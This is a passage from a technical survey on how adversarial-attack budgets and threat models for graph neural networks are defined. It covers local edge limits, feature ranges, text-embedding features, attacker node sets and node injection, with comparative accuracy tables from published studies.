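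Local limits were already common in attacks on single nodes and in proofs of robustness. According to Gosch and colleagues, their attack LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD, was the first to enforce both kinds of limit while attacking many nodes together. In their definition of the admissible set, however, they print the local condition as

‖ Σ_v (A′_uv − A_uv) ‖₀ ≤ Δ_u.

The sum inside the bars is a single number, the change in the degree of u. An insertion adds 1 and a deletion subtracts 1, so an attacker could replace every neighbour of u and the sum would still be 0. The ℓ0 norm of a single number is also at most 1, so the printed condition would never restrict a node with a budget of one flip or more. Gosch and colleagues clearly mean the number of changed entries in the row. Their attack enforces the budget by limiting the row sums of P, and their pseudocode counts each flip toward the budgets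 of both endpoints.

### Separate limits for insertions and deletions

A single budget counts adding an edge and deleting one as equal changes, although the attacker has far more possible edges to add than existing edges to delete. Cora-ML has 3,938,664 pairs of nodes without an edge, about 494 for every edge. A budget of 399 flips equals 5% of the possible deletions but only 0.01% of the possible insertions. With a single budget, 81% of the flips that Metattack made on Cora-ML were insertions.

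Two separate limits fit the same notation:

Σ (1 − A_uv) P_uv ≤ Δ⁺ and Σ A_uv P_uv ≤ Δ⁻, each summed over all pairs with u < v.

The first sum counts only pairs that had no link, and the second only pairs that had one. Every graph that satisfies both conditions lies within the shared budget Δ⁺ + Δ⁻, so a model that is robust under the shared budget is also robust under the separate budgets.

The reverse is false. In the toy graph, v is robust against any number of deletions, because its own score of 0.2 is positive and remains when both neighbours are gone. In a study that allowed only deletions, v would appear robust, even though an attacker who may also insert a single link can fool the model. Zügner and Günnemann restrict deletions more mildly, requiring that no node lose all its links. In the toy graph, this rules out deleting v's links to both neighbours without adding a link, which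 would not have fooled the model anyway.

Gosch and colleagues set separate limits on edge deletions and insertions in their robustness certificates, which prove that no attack within those limits can change a prediction. The model classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph, and the method takes a majority vote. For an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML, the vote was provably correct on 37.6% of the nodes when the attacker could change nothing, 29.9% when the attacker could delete one edge, and 23.6% when the attacker could insert one. The share was 14.3% with five deletions allowed, higher than the 9.6% with two insertions.

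Those figures suggest that an insertion does more harm than a deletion, but part of the gap comes from the method. It randomly deletes 60% of the existing links and adds only 1% of the missing ones, so the voting model is exposed to deletions at a much higher rate. Still, one combined number would have hidden the difference.

### What local limits do to measured accuracy

Gosch and colleagues attacked the same models with PR-BCD, which enforces only a global budget, and with LR-BCD, which also enforces a local one. They set the local budget to half of each node's degree and used an inductive setting. The budget percentages are relative to the number of links of the test nodes. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary GCN in per cent, averaged over three data splits. Squirrel is a network in which linked nodes often belong to different classes.

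| Data | Clean | 10%, global only | 10%, with local limits | 25%, global only | 25%, with local limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 38.0 | 48.5 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 52.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 12.1 | 20.1 | 6.9 | 15.8 |

On Cora-ML, an attack with a 25% budget lowers accuracy by 44.5 points under the global limit alone and by 34 points when local limits also apply. On Squirrel, adding local limits raises the remaining accuracy from 6.9% to 15.8%. The gap shrinks as the budget gets smaller. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the two accuracies are 66.2% and 66.0%, probably because an attack with few flips rarely needs to change more edges at a node than half its degree.

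The local limits seem to explain most of the gap. When Gosch and colleagues ran LR-BCD on Cora-ML without these limits, it did about as much damage as PR-BCD, which suggests that the difference in how the two attacks search matters little.

Results for the graph attention network (GAT) differ. On Cora-ML with a 25% budget, its accuracy was 33.1% under the global limit alone and 27.1% with local limits added. Every graph that satisfies both limits also satisfies the global one, so the true worst-case accuracy under the global limit must be 27.1% or lower. The higher figure results from PR-BCD's failure to find the worst case rather than from a property of the model.

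This failure can reverse a comparison between models. On Citeseer with a 25% budget, a GAT trained on both real and predicted labels had an accuracy of 48.0% under the global limit, ten points more than an ordinary GCN. With local limits, the GAT had an accuracy of 38.6% and the GCN 45.3%.

Gosch and colleagues also counted how many false links each fooled node had received, using PR-BCD on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%. They report that a majority of the successfully attacked nodes had more link changes than original links, although in the figure caption they write only "a notable amount". Many of the errors under a global budget therefore occur at nodes whose neighbourhood the attacker has largely replaced, and it is doubtful whether the original class is still correct for those nodes.

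The choice of limits also affects defences, because adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks those limits allow. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, which learns a weight for each number of steps along the edges, against attacks with only a global limit. The weights for zero and two steps became large, the weight for four steps somewhat smaller, and the weights for odd numbers of steps almost zero. A node's own information can travel to its neighbours and back in two steps, so the even-step weights mostly carry information about the node itself, and the model made almost no use of the graph. When trained with local limits, the model continued to use information from neighbouring nodes.

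On Citeseer, each version did better against the kind of attack it had trained on. With a budget of 25% and local limits, the version trained with local limits reached 70.1% and the version trained under the global limit alone reached 68.5%. Without local limits, they reached 60.9% and 64.3% respectively. On Cora-ML, the version that had learned to neglect the links was ahead in both tests, although its lead with local limits, 76.7% against 74.4%, is smaller than the standard errors. A model gains by ignoring edges under any edge budget, and it gains more as the budget grows.

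## Budgets and ranges for features

Edge flips don't affect a model that ignores links, but its predictions then depend entirely on the nodes' features, which an attacker can also change. A fraudster who controls an account can rewrite its profile as easily as follow another account. Limiting feature changes takes more decisions than limiting edge flips, because an entry of A can only switch between 0 and 1, while an entry of X may be binary, a word count, or a real number with no natural maximum.

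### Counting changed words

For binary features, the usual measure is again the ℓ0 distance ‖X′ − X‖₀, the number of words that the attacker adds to or deletes from the nodes' descriptions. X is not symmetric, so each change counts once, without the factor of two that appears in edge budgets.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, explain why they did not copy the bounds from work on images. Proofs of robustness for images often let each value move by less than 0.1, which, as with edges, would forbid every change to binary data. They keep the links fixed and instead allow every X′ with entries 0 and 1 that satisfies

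‖X′ − X‖₀ ≤ Q and ‖X′_u − X_u‖₀ ≤ q for every node u,

where X_u is the row of node u. For a two-layer GCN, Q is a budget for the nodes within two links of the target, and every target has its own.

The local limit q is meant to stop the attacker from rewriting a single node. Zügner and Günnemann set it to 1% of the number of words, which is 28 on their version of Cora-ML (2,879 words), 37 on Citeseer (3,703 words) and 5 on PubMed (500 words). Their main results are for Q = 12, so the local limit has no effect on Cora-ML and Citeseer, where the attacker can make all 12 changes in one paper. On PubMed, the attacker needs at least three papers to make 12 changes.

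The table gives the share of nodes for which they could prove that no change within these limits alters the prediction, with Q = 12.

| Data | Ordinary GCN | GCN trained for Q = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% |
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% |

The training reduced accuracy on unlabelled nodes by almost nothing. For an ordinary GCN on Citeseer, attacks succeeded on two thirds of the nodes, so the low share of nodes proven robust there is mostly due to real weakness and not just a cautious proof.

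Nodes of medium degree were the most robust to changed words. A node with few neighbours depends heavily on each of them, but a node with many neighbours gives the attacker more words to alter. High degree therefore protects less clearly against changed words than against a fixed number of edge flips.

A limit set as a percentage of all possible words can also allow changes to a large share of the words a node has. If a Cora paper contains 20 of the 1,433 listed words, a 2% limit allows 28 changes, enough to delete all 20 words and add eight others. A limit based on the number of words the node has, like the half-degree rule for links, would prevent this.

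### Row normalisation

Many models transform the zeros and ones in X before using them. Kipf and Welling, for example, divide each row by its sum before training, so a paper with 20 words has 20 entries of 1/20 = 0.05. If an attacker adds one word, the row has 21 entries of 1/21, or about 0.048, so all 21 entries have changed. Deleting a word changes 20 entries, because its own entry falls to 0 and the other 19 rise to 1/19. A budget of 12 counted on the normalised matrix would rule out even a single-word change to this paper, so a study has to state whether it counts changes before or after normalisation.

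Normalisation also changes which words are worth adding. In Nettack's linear surrogate, let g_i be the amount by which word i favours a particular wrong class over the old class. Without normalisation, adding word i to the description of node u raises the attacker's objective for the target v by

[Â²]_vu · g_i,

whatever other words u has. If u has n words whose average g is m, then with normalisation the increase is

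[Â²]_vu · (g_i − m) / (n + 1).

A word with g_i = 0 favors neither class, so adding it has no effect in the first case. In the second case, adding it helps the attacker whenever m is negative, because it dilutes the words that support the correct class. With n = 20 and m = −0.5, one such word adds 0.5/21 ≈ 0.024 before multiplying by [Â²]_vu. The effect is larger for short descriptions.

Zügner and Günnemann's proofs assume that the first layer is linear in X. Dividing each row of X by its sum breaks that assumption, so a certificate for the raw matrix does not automatically hold for a model that normalises it.

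### How far a real number may move

For real-valued features, limiting the number of changed entries is not enough, because one entry could change by any amount. Two common limits on the size of the change, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds, come from work on adversarial attacks against image classifiers.

In the toy graph, the scores of v and its two neighbours (0.2, 1 and 1) average 0.733. If the attacker can change every score by up to ε, they can lower the average by at most ε, so they can flip the prediction when ε exceeds 0.733. If the attacker controls only one neighbour and scores must stay between −1 and 1, the lowest possible average is (0.2 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.067, so the prediction cannot flip. Without a range limit, the attacker can set that neighbour's score to −5, which lowers the average to (0.2 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1.267 and flips the prediction.

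The table shows how large a change must be under each measure. In the first three rows, the change must exceed the number given.

| Measure | Any of the three scores may change | Only one neighbour may change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, largest single change | 0.733 | 2.2 |
| ℓ2, Euclidean length | 1.270 | 2.2 |
| ℓ1, sum of absolute changes | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| ℓ0, no range limit | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ0, scores within [−1, 1] | 2 | impossible |

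With the range limit, an attacker who controls one neighbour cannot change the prediction under any measure, because the neighbour's value would have to fall below −1.2.

The choice of measure also affects how much a node's links protect it. If v has d neighbours with the score 1, an attacker who may change every score by up to ε needs ε > (d + 0.2)/(d + 1), which is 0.6 for one neighbour and 0.984 for fifty. An attacker who can set a limited number of neighbours to −1 needs to change one when d = 1 but 26 when d = 50. Having many neighbours therefore protects a node much less under a bound that applies to every node at once than under a limit on how many nodes may change.

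An ℓ2 radius is ambiguous for a matrix, because "2-norm" can mean either the entrywise norm or the spectral norm. The entrywise norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If an attacker flips 100 binary entries, no two of them in the same row or column, the entrywise distance is 10 and the spectral distance is 1. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) estimates robustness to feature attacks with p = 2, a radius of 10 and 100 samples per graph, and measures the resulting change in the output with the spectral norm. On Cora, an entrywise radius of 10 would allow 100 flipped words or a shift of about 0.005 in all 3,880,564 entries. The estimate is also an expected value over samples, which can look far better than the worst case, as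 the noisy handwritten digits showed.

### Ranges taken from the data

Unlike pixel values, most real-valued node features have no fixed minimum or maximum, so studies often require every altered value to lie between the smallest and largest values in X. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) applies such a range to the features of nodes that the attacker adds. In its other scenario, the attacker alters the existing graph and may change only edges.

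They first rescale the features to make the limits comparable between data sets:

X_new = (2/π) · arctan( (X − mean) / standard deviation ).

The result always lies between −1 and 1. In the table, Flickr is a network of online images, Reddit is a network of posts, and AMiner is a citation network.

| Data | Features per node | Original range | Range after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 302 | −2.30 to 2.40 | −0.94 to 0.94 |
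| Citeseer | 768 | −4.55 to 1.67 | −0.96 to 0.89 |
| Flickr | 500 | −0.90 to 269.96 | −0.47 to 1.00 |
| Reddit | 602 | −28.19 to 120.96 | −0.98 to 0.99 |
| AMiner | 100 | −1.74 to 1.62 | −0.93 to 0.93 |

Rescaling puts all five data sets on one scale, but equal steps on that scale correspond to very unequal steps in the original data. A step from 0 to 0.09 corresponds to 0.14 standard deviations, while a step from 0.90 to 0.99 corresponds to about 57, from 6.3 to 63.7 standard deviations above the mean. An ℓ∞ bound on the rescaled features therefore allows far larger changes to extreme values than to typical ones. An example configuration by Zheng and colleagues for an attack on Cora restricts new values to between −0.9 and 0.9, which still allows values up to 6.3 standard deviations from the mean.

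It also matters whether the range is set for the whole feature matrix or for each column. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) limits the features of added nodes to the range between the smallest and largest entries of the whole matrix. On the original Flickr data, a value of 269.96 in one column would then permit the same value in all 500 columns, including columns where no value comes close to it. Separate limits for each column would prevent this, but they would still allow combinations of individually plausible values that no real node has.

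### Few nodes and few entries

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, combine a count with a range. Their attacker picks a small set of nodes, excluding those with the highest degree, and changes a few features in each. Links stay fixed, and the model has already finished training. For an altered node u the condition is

lb ≤ X′_u ≤ ub and ‖X′_u − X_u‖₀ ≤ B,

where lb and ub are the lower and upper limits and B is the number of entries that may change. On the three citation networks, the attacker may alter 1% of the nodes and 2% of the features of each. On Flickr and Reddit, the limits are 0.1% of the nodes and 5% of the features. The table converts these percentages into counts, rounded down, and gives the accuracy of a GCN in per cent.

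| Data | Altered nodes | Altered entries per node | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24 of 2,485 | 28 of 1,433 | 86.3 | 67.6 |
| Citeseer | 33 of 3,327 | 74 of 3,703 | 74.9 | 57.1 |
| PubMed | 197 of 19,717 | 10 of 500 | 85.0 | 61.1 |
| Flickr | 89 of 89,250 | 25 of 500 | 51.9 | 44.5 |
| Reddit | 232 of 232,965 | 30 of 602 | 94.1 | 73.1 |

On Cora this amounts to at most 672 changed entries across the whole global attack. That number is not comparable with Q = 12 in the proofs above, where each target gets its own budget. The result also depends on how many nodes the attacker can alter. When Yang and colleagues let the attacker alter 5% of the nodes in the smaller graphs, GCN accuracy fell to 24.5% on average.

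The same number of changed entries can be a mild or a severe budget, depending on the range of allowed values. Yang and colleagues choose the changes on a linear surrogate, so changing an entry from x to x′ adds ω(x′ − x) to the attacker's objective, where ω is the entry's weight. The best new value is always the upper limit of the range if ω is positive and the lower limit if ω is negative. Doubling the distance from x to that limit doubles the gain.

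For Flickr and Reddit, Yang and colleagues set the limits to the smallest and largest feature values in the whole data set. They think the wide range explains the large losses on Reddit, where the accuracy of a GAT fell from 93.4% to 16.4%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points across runs. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the original Flickr data have an even wider range and accuracy fell much less there. Reddit also has at least five times as many links per node as Flickr, so each altered node reaches more others, and a model that classifies only half of the Flickr nodes correctly before the attack has less accuracy to lose.

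### One budget for links and words

In Nettack, a changed word and an edge flip use the same amount of one shared budget:

Σ |X′_ui − X_ui| + Σ |A′_uv − A_uv| ≤ Δ,

with the first sum over all nodes and words and the second over all pairs u < v. At each step, the algorithm finds the best allowed edge flip and the best allowed feature change, and makes whichever raises the objective more. Finding the best feature change is easy. The surrogate's scores are linear in X, so here the gradient gives the exact effect of a flip, unlike for edges. A rule about which words occur together further restricts the additions.

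Zügner and colleagues compared attacks that change only links, only features, or both on the surrogate model. Changing only links raised the attacker's objective more than changing only features. Changing both raised it most, and about three changes were enough on average to misclassify the target. This order makes sense because a new link brings in a neighbour's entire description, while a feature change alters one word. The combined attack's lead is also expected, since its admissible set contains those of the other two.

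In the toy graph, the order of the feature-only and link-only attacks is reversed. If changing a score counts as one change and scores must stay within [−1, 1], the attacker needs two changes to fool the model with features alone and three with links alone. Each toy node has only one feature, so a single change replaces its whole description. How the two attacks compare therefore depends on how much of a node's description one feature entry holds.

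Ngo and colleagues also ran feature-changing versions of five attacks on undefended models, using the three citation networks. The results were nearly the same as for their attacks on links. For a GCN on Cora, with Δ = 1 and the attack made after training, Nettack fooled the model on 29.33% of targets, compared with 29.60% for the structural version, and PR-BCD on 31.07%, compared with 32.13%. Across all settings, attacks succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree targets and 11.92% of high-degree ones. If the new versions changed only features, such close agreement is hard to reconcile with the gap that Zügner and colleagues found. The new versions may well have been able to flip edges too, in which case the figures are weak evidence about features alone.

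A good argument for a shared budget is that it lets the search find the most damaging mixture of edge and feature changes, which nobody knows in advance. An attacker who has hijacked an account, for example, can edit its profile, add links, or do both. A model is robust at a shared budget of Δ exactly when it is robust for every way of splitting Δ into Δ_A edge flips and Δ_X feature changes, because the shared admissible set is the union of the admissible sets for those splits.

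The weakness of a shared budget is that it counts one feature change as equal to one edge change. Nothing about a citation network implies that changing a word in an abstract is equivalent to adding or removing a citation, and one may be much harder for an attacker than the other. One could weight the two kinds of change differently, but the weights would still need a justification.

When features are real numbers, how many edge flips a feature change is worth becomes arbitrary, because the sum of absolute differences depends on the features' scale. Moving one Reddit feature across its full original range would use as much budget as 149 edge flips. After the rescaling by Zheng and colleagues, the same move would use less budget than two flips. Counting changed entries instead removes this dependence, but a tiny change then uses as much budget as a huge one.

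*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack* shows how a mixed definition can go wrong. For attacks that modify an existing graph, it prints the conditions

Δ_A + Δ_X ≤ Δ, ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ Δ_A and ‖X′ − X‖_∞ ≤ ε.

Δ_X is supposed to count feature changes, but no condition connects it to X′. Taken literally, the definition lets the attacker set Δ_X to zero, use the whole budget on edges, and still change every feature of every node by ε.

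Separate budgets avoid the exchange rate. Zheng and colleagues define an attack in general by two conditions,

d_A(A′, A) ≤ Δ_A and d_X(X′, X) ≤ Δ_X,

where each distance can suit its own matrix, for example a count for edges and a range for features. In the toy graph, v withstands two edge flips without a feature change and one feature change without an edge flip. One of each fools the model, because the attacker can set one neighbour to −1 and delete the other, which gives (0.2 − 1)/2 = −0.4. A single shared budget of Δ = 2 would only show that v is not robust. The separate results show which combinations are dangerous, at the cost of more experiments and a table where a single number used to be.

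### Features that encode text

A language model φ can encode the text t_u of each node u as a vector, or embedding, X_u = φ(t_u). An attacker who edits this text, such as a paper's abstract, replaces t_u with a new text t′_u, and the classifier receives φ(t′_u). The attacker can therefore produce only vectors that φ assigns to some text.

When node features are text embeddings, the limits discussed so far do not ensure that a perturbed vector is the embedding of some text. A ball around X_u contains infinitely many vectors, but replacing one word in a 150-word abstract, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, gives only about 4.5 million texts, each with one embedding. Most vectors in the ball are therefore not embeddings of these texts, and some may not be the embedding of any text.

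Range limits can admit impossible vectors even more easily. Some encoders scale every embedding to length 1. Suppose such an embedding has 768 entries and the largest absolute value anywhere in the data is 0.3. An attacker who may push 5% of the entries to the ends of the range can set 38 entries to ±0.3. The altered vector then has a length of at least √(38 × 0.09), or about 1.85, so it cannot be the embedding of any text. An attack that moves every altered entry to an end of the range, like the one by Yang and colleagues, would tend to produce such vectors.

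A successful attack on embeddings therefore does not prove that an actual text can fool the model. To show that, the attacker has to find a text whose embedding lies near the desired vector, encode it again and run the model on the result, because the text's real embedding may fall outside the region where the prediction changes.

A failed attack on embeddings does not prove robustness to text edits either, because a small edit to a text can move its embedding a long way. Suppose the scores in the toy graph come from an encoder, and changing one word in a neighbour's text can lower that neighbour's score from 1 to −0.4. If every score may move by at most 0.5, the lowest average is 0.233 and v counts as robust. But changing one word in each neighbour's text gives (0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4)/3 = −0.2, and the model misclassifies v. Robustness to all embeddings in the ball guarantees robustness to text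 edits only if the ball contains the embedding of every text the attacker may write.

Defining the allowed changes on the texts avoids both errors. The definition allows any X′ whose altered rows have the form φ(t′_u), where each t′_u belongs to a set of permitted edited texts, such as those with at most k words replaced. This fits an attacker who can only submit text to a system that computes the embeddings itself. A ball of vectors fits better if the attacker can write to the stored embeddings, or if the aim is to measure the effect of numerical noise. A limit on the number of edited words doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning, since adding the single word "not" can reverse it.

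Defining the budget on texts also makes encoders easier to compare. An ε of 0.1 allows a different relative change for each encoder, because their vectors have different lengths and spreads. Replacing three words is the same edit for every encoder, so a difference in accuracy reflects the combined encoder and graph model that an attacker who edits text would face.

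## Which nodes the attacker controls

A budget limits how much an attacker may change, but not where. With a budget of 399 flips on Cora-ML, the attacker could change the links of any of the 2,810 papers, whereas a fraudster with three accounts can edit only those three.

### Attacker nodes

Zügner and colleagues built this limit into Nettack. They give the attacker a set S of attacker nodes and require, in addition to the budget, that

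X′_ui ≠ X_ui only if u is in S, and A′_uv ≠ A_uv only if u or v is in S.

Features can change only at nodes in the attacker set S, and an edge can change only if at least one of its ends is in S. An attacker with five nodes in Cora-ML can flip 5 × 2,809 − 10 = 14,035 node pairs, about 0.36% of all pairs (subtracting 10 avoids counting the pairs within S twice). If S contains every node, these conditions have no effect.

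The attacker can change an edge if at least one of its endpoints is an attacker node, so an attacker node can link to any other node. This fits a platform where anyone can follow anyone, but not one where the other person has to accept a friend request.

An attack is direct if S contains only the target v, and an influencer attack if v is not in S. Taken literally, the condition still lets an influencer add or delete its own link to v, since one end of that link is in S. *Graphfool* (2021) uses a stricter definition, in which an indirect attack may change only edges that do not touch the target. Results for "indirect" attacks are therefore not always comparable across papers.

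The choice of S can matter more than the budget. In the toy graph (v at 0.2, its two neighbours at 1, all other nodes at −1), with scores limited to between −1 and 1, an attacker who controls only one neighbour or only one other node cannot fool the model, however large the budget. An attacker who controls one of each can do it with two changes, setting the neighbour to −1 and connecting the other node to v, which gives (0.2 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = −0.2.

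### How much weaker indirect attacks are

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues compared direct and influencer attacks with the same budget, the target's degree plus two. For the influencer attacks, they picked five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood as attackers. The table gives the fraction of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after training on the altered graph.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
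|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Random false links at the target | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Random links from the target to nodes of other classes did more damage than an influencer attack, which made carefully chosen changes at five other nodes. The gap is largest on PolBlogs, probably because a blog there has 27 links on average, so five neighbours supply only a small part of the information the model combines. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, while an influencer attack needed about 75%.

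Later studies also found indirect attacks weaker than direct ones. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) reported this for several kinds of GNN, and *Graphfool* performed particularly poorly in indirect attacks on PolBlogs.

Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, reached much higher success rates by changing the features of a single node without changing any links. Against a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, the attack succeeded in every case from a direct neighbour and in 92% of cases from a node two links away. Nettack with one influencer succeeded in 68%. From three links away, Takahashi's attack never worked on Cora-ML, as expected, because a two-layer model's prediction does not use features from that distance. The 8% success rate reported on Citeseer from three links away therefore cannot be a real effect.

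These rates are for an attacker under very loose constraints. Takahashi set no budget in advance and let feature entries take any value between 0 and 1, although a word is either present in a paper or absent. When the change had a Euclidean length of at most 1, which is the length of a change that adds one word, attacks from a random node two links away succeeded in only about 40% of cases.

Picking the node well raised this to about 65%. Takahashi scores each node two links from the target by summing 1/degree over the nodes that connect the two. A node that reaches the target through neighbours with two and four links scores 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, while one that reaches it through a hub with 50 links scores 0.02. Hubs count for less because they average the altered features with those of many other nodes. On Cora-ML, altering the highest-scoring node took the smallest change in 85% of cases.

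Indirect attacks also change the predictions for nodes other than the target. Changing a direct neighbour of the target altered 11 other predictions on average, and changing a node two links away altered 22. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would have to keep these numbers low, but a budget on edge and feature changes does not measure them.

### When the attacker must choose the nodes

In an influencer attack, S is given. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, make it part of what the attacker chooses:

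maximise L( f_θ(G′) ) over S, with |S| ≤ r and d_u ≤ m for every node u in S.

Ma and colleagues let the attacker alter at most r nodes, none with a degree above m. They use high-degree nodes to represent celebrity accounts, which they consider much harder to take over than a few bot accounts. The attacker leaves the links fixed and makes the same small change to the features of every chosen node, so the result depends only on which nodes the attacker picks.

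Choosing which nodes to control is itself a hard search problem. On a graph with 2,708 nodes, like Cora, there are more than 10⁶³ ways to pick 27 nodes (1%) after excluding the 10% with the highest degree. The attacker can't see the model's parameters or predictions, so they can't test a candidate set.

Ma and colleagues get around this with a random walk, which moves at each step to a random neighbour or stays where it is. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected rise in the loss from altering node u is proportional to

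I_u = Σ_j [M^L]_ju,

where M holds the probabilities of each step and L is the number of layers. [M^L]_ju is the probability that a walk starting at j is at u after L steps, so I_u measures how much all the nodes together draw on u. The attacker can compute it from the links alone.

Picking the nodes with the highest I_u raised the loss a great deal but caused few additional errors, because these nodes tend to influence the same part of the graph. A corrected version picks nodes one at a time. After each pick, it rules out the node's neighbours and stops counting the nodes that the pick already influences strongly. The table gives the percentage accuracy on Cora when the attacker altered 1% of the nodes and could not use the best-connected 10%. JK-Net is a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers, and the one tested here had seven.

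| How the attacker picks nodes | GCN, two layers | JK-Net, seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| At random | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Highest allowed degree | 78.2 | 60.7 |
| Random-walk score | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| Corrected score | 78.5 | 52.7 |

For JK-Net, accuracy differs by 16 points between attacks on randomly picked nodes and attacks on nodes picked by the corrected score, with the same number of nodes and the same change at each. Excluding the best-connected 30% of nodes instead of 10% raised the accuracy under the strongest attack from 52.7% to 59.1%. A study that reports only r therefore leaves out much of what determines the damage. The attacker also knew somewhat more than the setting suggests, because Ma and colleagues simulated knowledge of the subject by using the model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which 2% of the features to change and in which direction.

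Yang and colleagues also let the attacker alter only a few nodes. They score each node by counting the nodes in its neighbourhood whose predictions an allowed change could alter. An attacker who wants errors in one particular class can count only the nodes of that class.

### Adding new nodes

An attacker who controls no existing node may still be able to create some. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds n new nodes to the N existing ones, and the matrices gain rows:

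```
A′ = [ A   Eᵀ ]        X′ = [ X     ]
     [ E   O  ]             [ X_new ]
```

E is an n × N matrix of the links between new and old nodes. O is an n × n matrix of the links among the new nodes, and X_new holds the new nodes' features. The attacker chooses E, O and X_new, while A and X stay fixed. The new links can still change the predictions for old nodes.

The distance ‖A′ − A‖₀ is undefined here because the two matrices differ in size, so the budget has to take another form. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* uses three limits: at most Δ new nodes, between 1 and b links for each of them, and features within a range taken from the data. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, instead limit the total number of new links,

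‖E‖₀ + ½ ‖O‖₀ ≤ Δ,

where the factor ½ corrects for the double counting in the symmetric matrix O.

Injection is also a special case of Nettack's constraint. Suppose G already contains n extra nodes without links or features, and let S be the set of these nodes. An edge between two old nodes then has no end in S and cannot change, which gives the block form above. Wang and colleagues use this idea to adapt older attacks by adding the new nodes first and then treating them as existing ones.

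One new node is a larger unit than one flip because it brings its own features and several links. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack* proves that, against a fixed linear GNN, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack on existing nodes, with an equal or smaller budget. The proof replaces each false edge between u and v with a new node linked to both, gives that node features that have the same effect on u, and then adjusts the features to do more harm. The theorem counts each new node as one flip, but the node has two links, so the injection attack adds twice as many links as the attack it replaces.

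### Budgets for new nodes in practice

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker ten new nodes and 20 links for each target. On Cora, a GCN retrained on the altered graph classified 30.4% of the targets correctly, down from 92.8%. When the new nodes had random links and features, it classified 86.8% correctly. This budget is generous. If all ten new nodes link to a target that had four neighbours, ten of its 14 neighbours are fake, whereas the half-degree rule for local budgets would have allowed two new links.

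Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANI* that many new nodes with exactly the same degree would be easy to spot. They therefore give each new node the degree of a randomly chosen existing node, up to a maximum of twice the average (11 on Cora-ML). Each new node also gets as many non-zero features as an average real node.

Under this rule, adding 5% more nodes adds 10% more edges if the new nodes have the average degree, because each existing edge counts towards the degree of two nodes. The cap makes the actual figure slightly lower. On Cora-ML, GANI added 5% more nodes before training and raised a GCN's error rate from 14.6% to 19.2%. Metattack, which can flip any edge, raised it from 16.6% to 34.5% by flipping 10% of the edges of the same graph. Part of this gap comes from the search method, but the gap also suggests that causing many errors at once is much harder for an attacker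 who cannot change existing links.

Recent studies mostly differ in what the attacker knows and how few nodes it needs. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) allows one new node with one link, which must go to the target, so the attacker chooses only the node's features and can query the model for its scores. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified.

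| Attack | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| One random new node | 23.7 | 62.8 |
| Attack by Lan and Yuan | 63.8 | 88.8 |

On PubMed, a single random node nearly triples the error rate, so much of the damage there may come from the features the setup allows rather than from the attack method. The limit on features is also loose. Lan and Yuan define it as a number of non-zero entries, but during training they penalise only the sum of the entries, and the function that generates the entries never produces an exact zero.

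Two other studies give the attacker different information. In *PEANUT* (2026), the attacker sees the vectors that the model computes for the nodes and needs no surrogate model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the attacker does not know the nodes' data and links new nodes to those with the most neighbours, so that the false information spreads widely during training. GANI instead tends to link new nodes to those with few neighbours, which are easier to fool. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on making new nodes blend in with the graph, which the next section covers.

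### Matching the setting to the attacker

Several of these studies object to attacks that flip arbitrary edges for the same reason. Fang and colleagues note that it is rather difficult to tamper with other people's relationships or personal information on a social network, and Wang and colleagues say that attackers usually cannot manipulate existing users at all.

| Situation | Attacker nodes | What the attacker can change | Natural budget |
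|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster edits their own account | The target itself | Its features and links | Changes at one node |
| Hijacked accounts | A few existing nodes, rarely well connected | Their features and links | Number of accounts |
| Fake accounts | New nodes only | Their features and links | Accounts, and links per account |
| Purchased links | Existing nodes that sell links | New links only, no features | Money |

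The first row is a direct attack, which needs no special access and was the most damaging kind in the 2018 results. Wang and colleagues give the example of criminals improving their credit rating by connecting to people with high ratings. Fake accounts suit an attacker who, as Lan and Yuan put it, can create new entities but cannot modify historical records. Purchased links don't exactly fit Nettack's constraint or injection, because the seller adds a link but keeps the account.

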